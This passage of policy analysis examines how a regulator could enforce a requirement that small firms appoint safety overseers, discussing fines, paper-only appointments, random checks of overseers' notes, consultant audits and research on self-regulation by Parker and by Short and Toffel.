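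Few owners calculate like this, and a larger fine would not persuade an owner who sees no hazards. But the calculation shows that visits alone cannot enforce a duty on hundreds of thousands of small firms.

Fining firms that don't appoint an overseer also does nothing about appointments that exist only on paper, since a firm can avoid the fine by putting a name on a form. The authority would have to check the overseers' work. It could do part of this by writing to a random sample of firms and asking for their overseer's latest notes, as researchers did with NHS safety files. This would expose the firms that have no notes to send. To find out whether the notes were accurate, somebody would have to repeat a few of the checks, as the engineers did in Gujarat for one reading in five.

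Reviews by private consultants are a weaker substitute. Parker (2003) studied the audits that Australian regulators required of companies accused of breaking the law, and found that they were mainly useful as management reviews that prompted the company to do better. Such a review could help a small firm whose owner is willing to learn, but it offers little assurance about an owner who is not, particularly if the owner chooses the consultant.

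Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Plants with a poor record were significantly less likely to keep their promises to police themselves, and Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace enforcement that deters. If small firms behave the same way, those that most need an overseer will be the most likely to leave the post empty, and an authority that spreads its few checks evenly will mostly visit firms that were already policing themselves.
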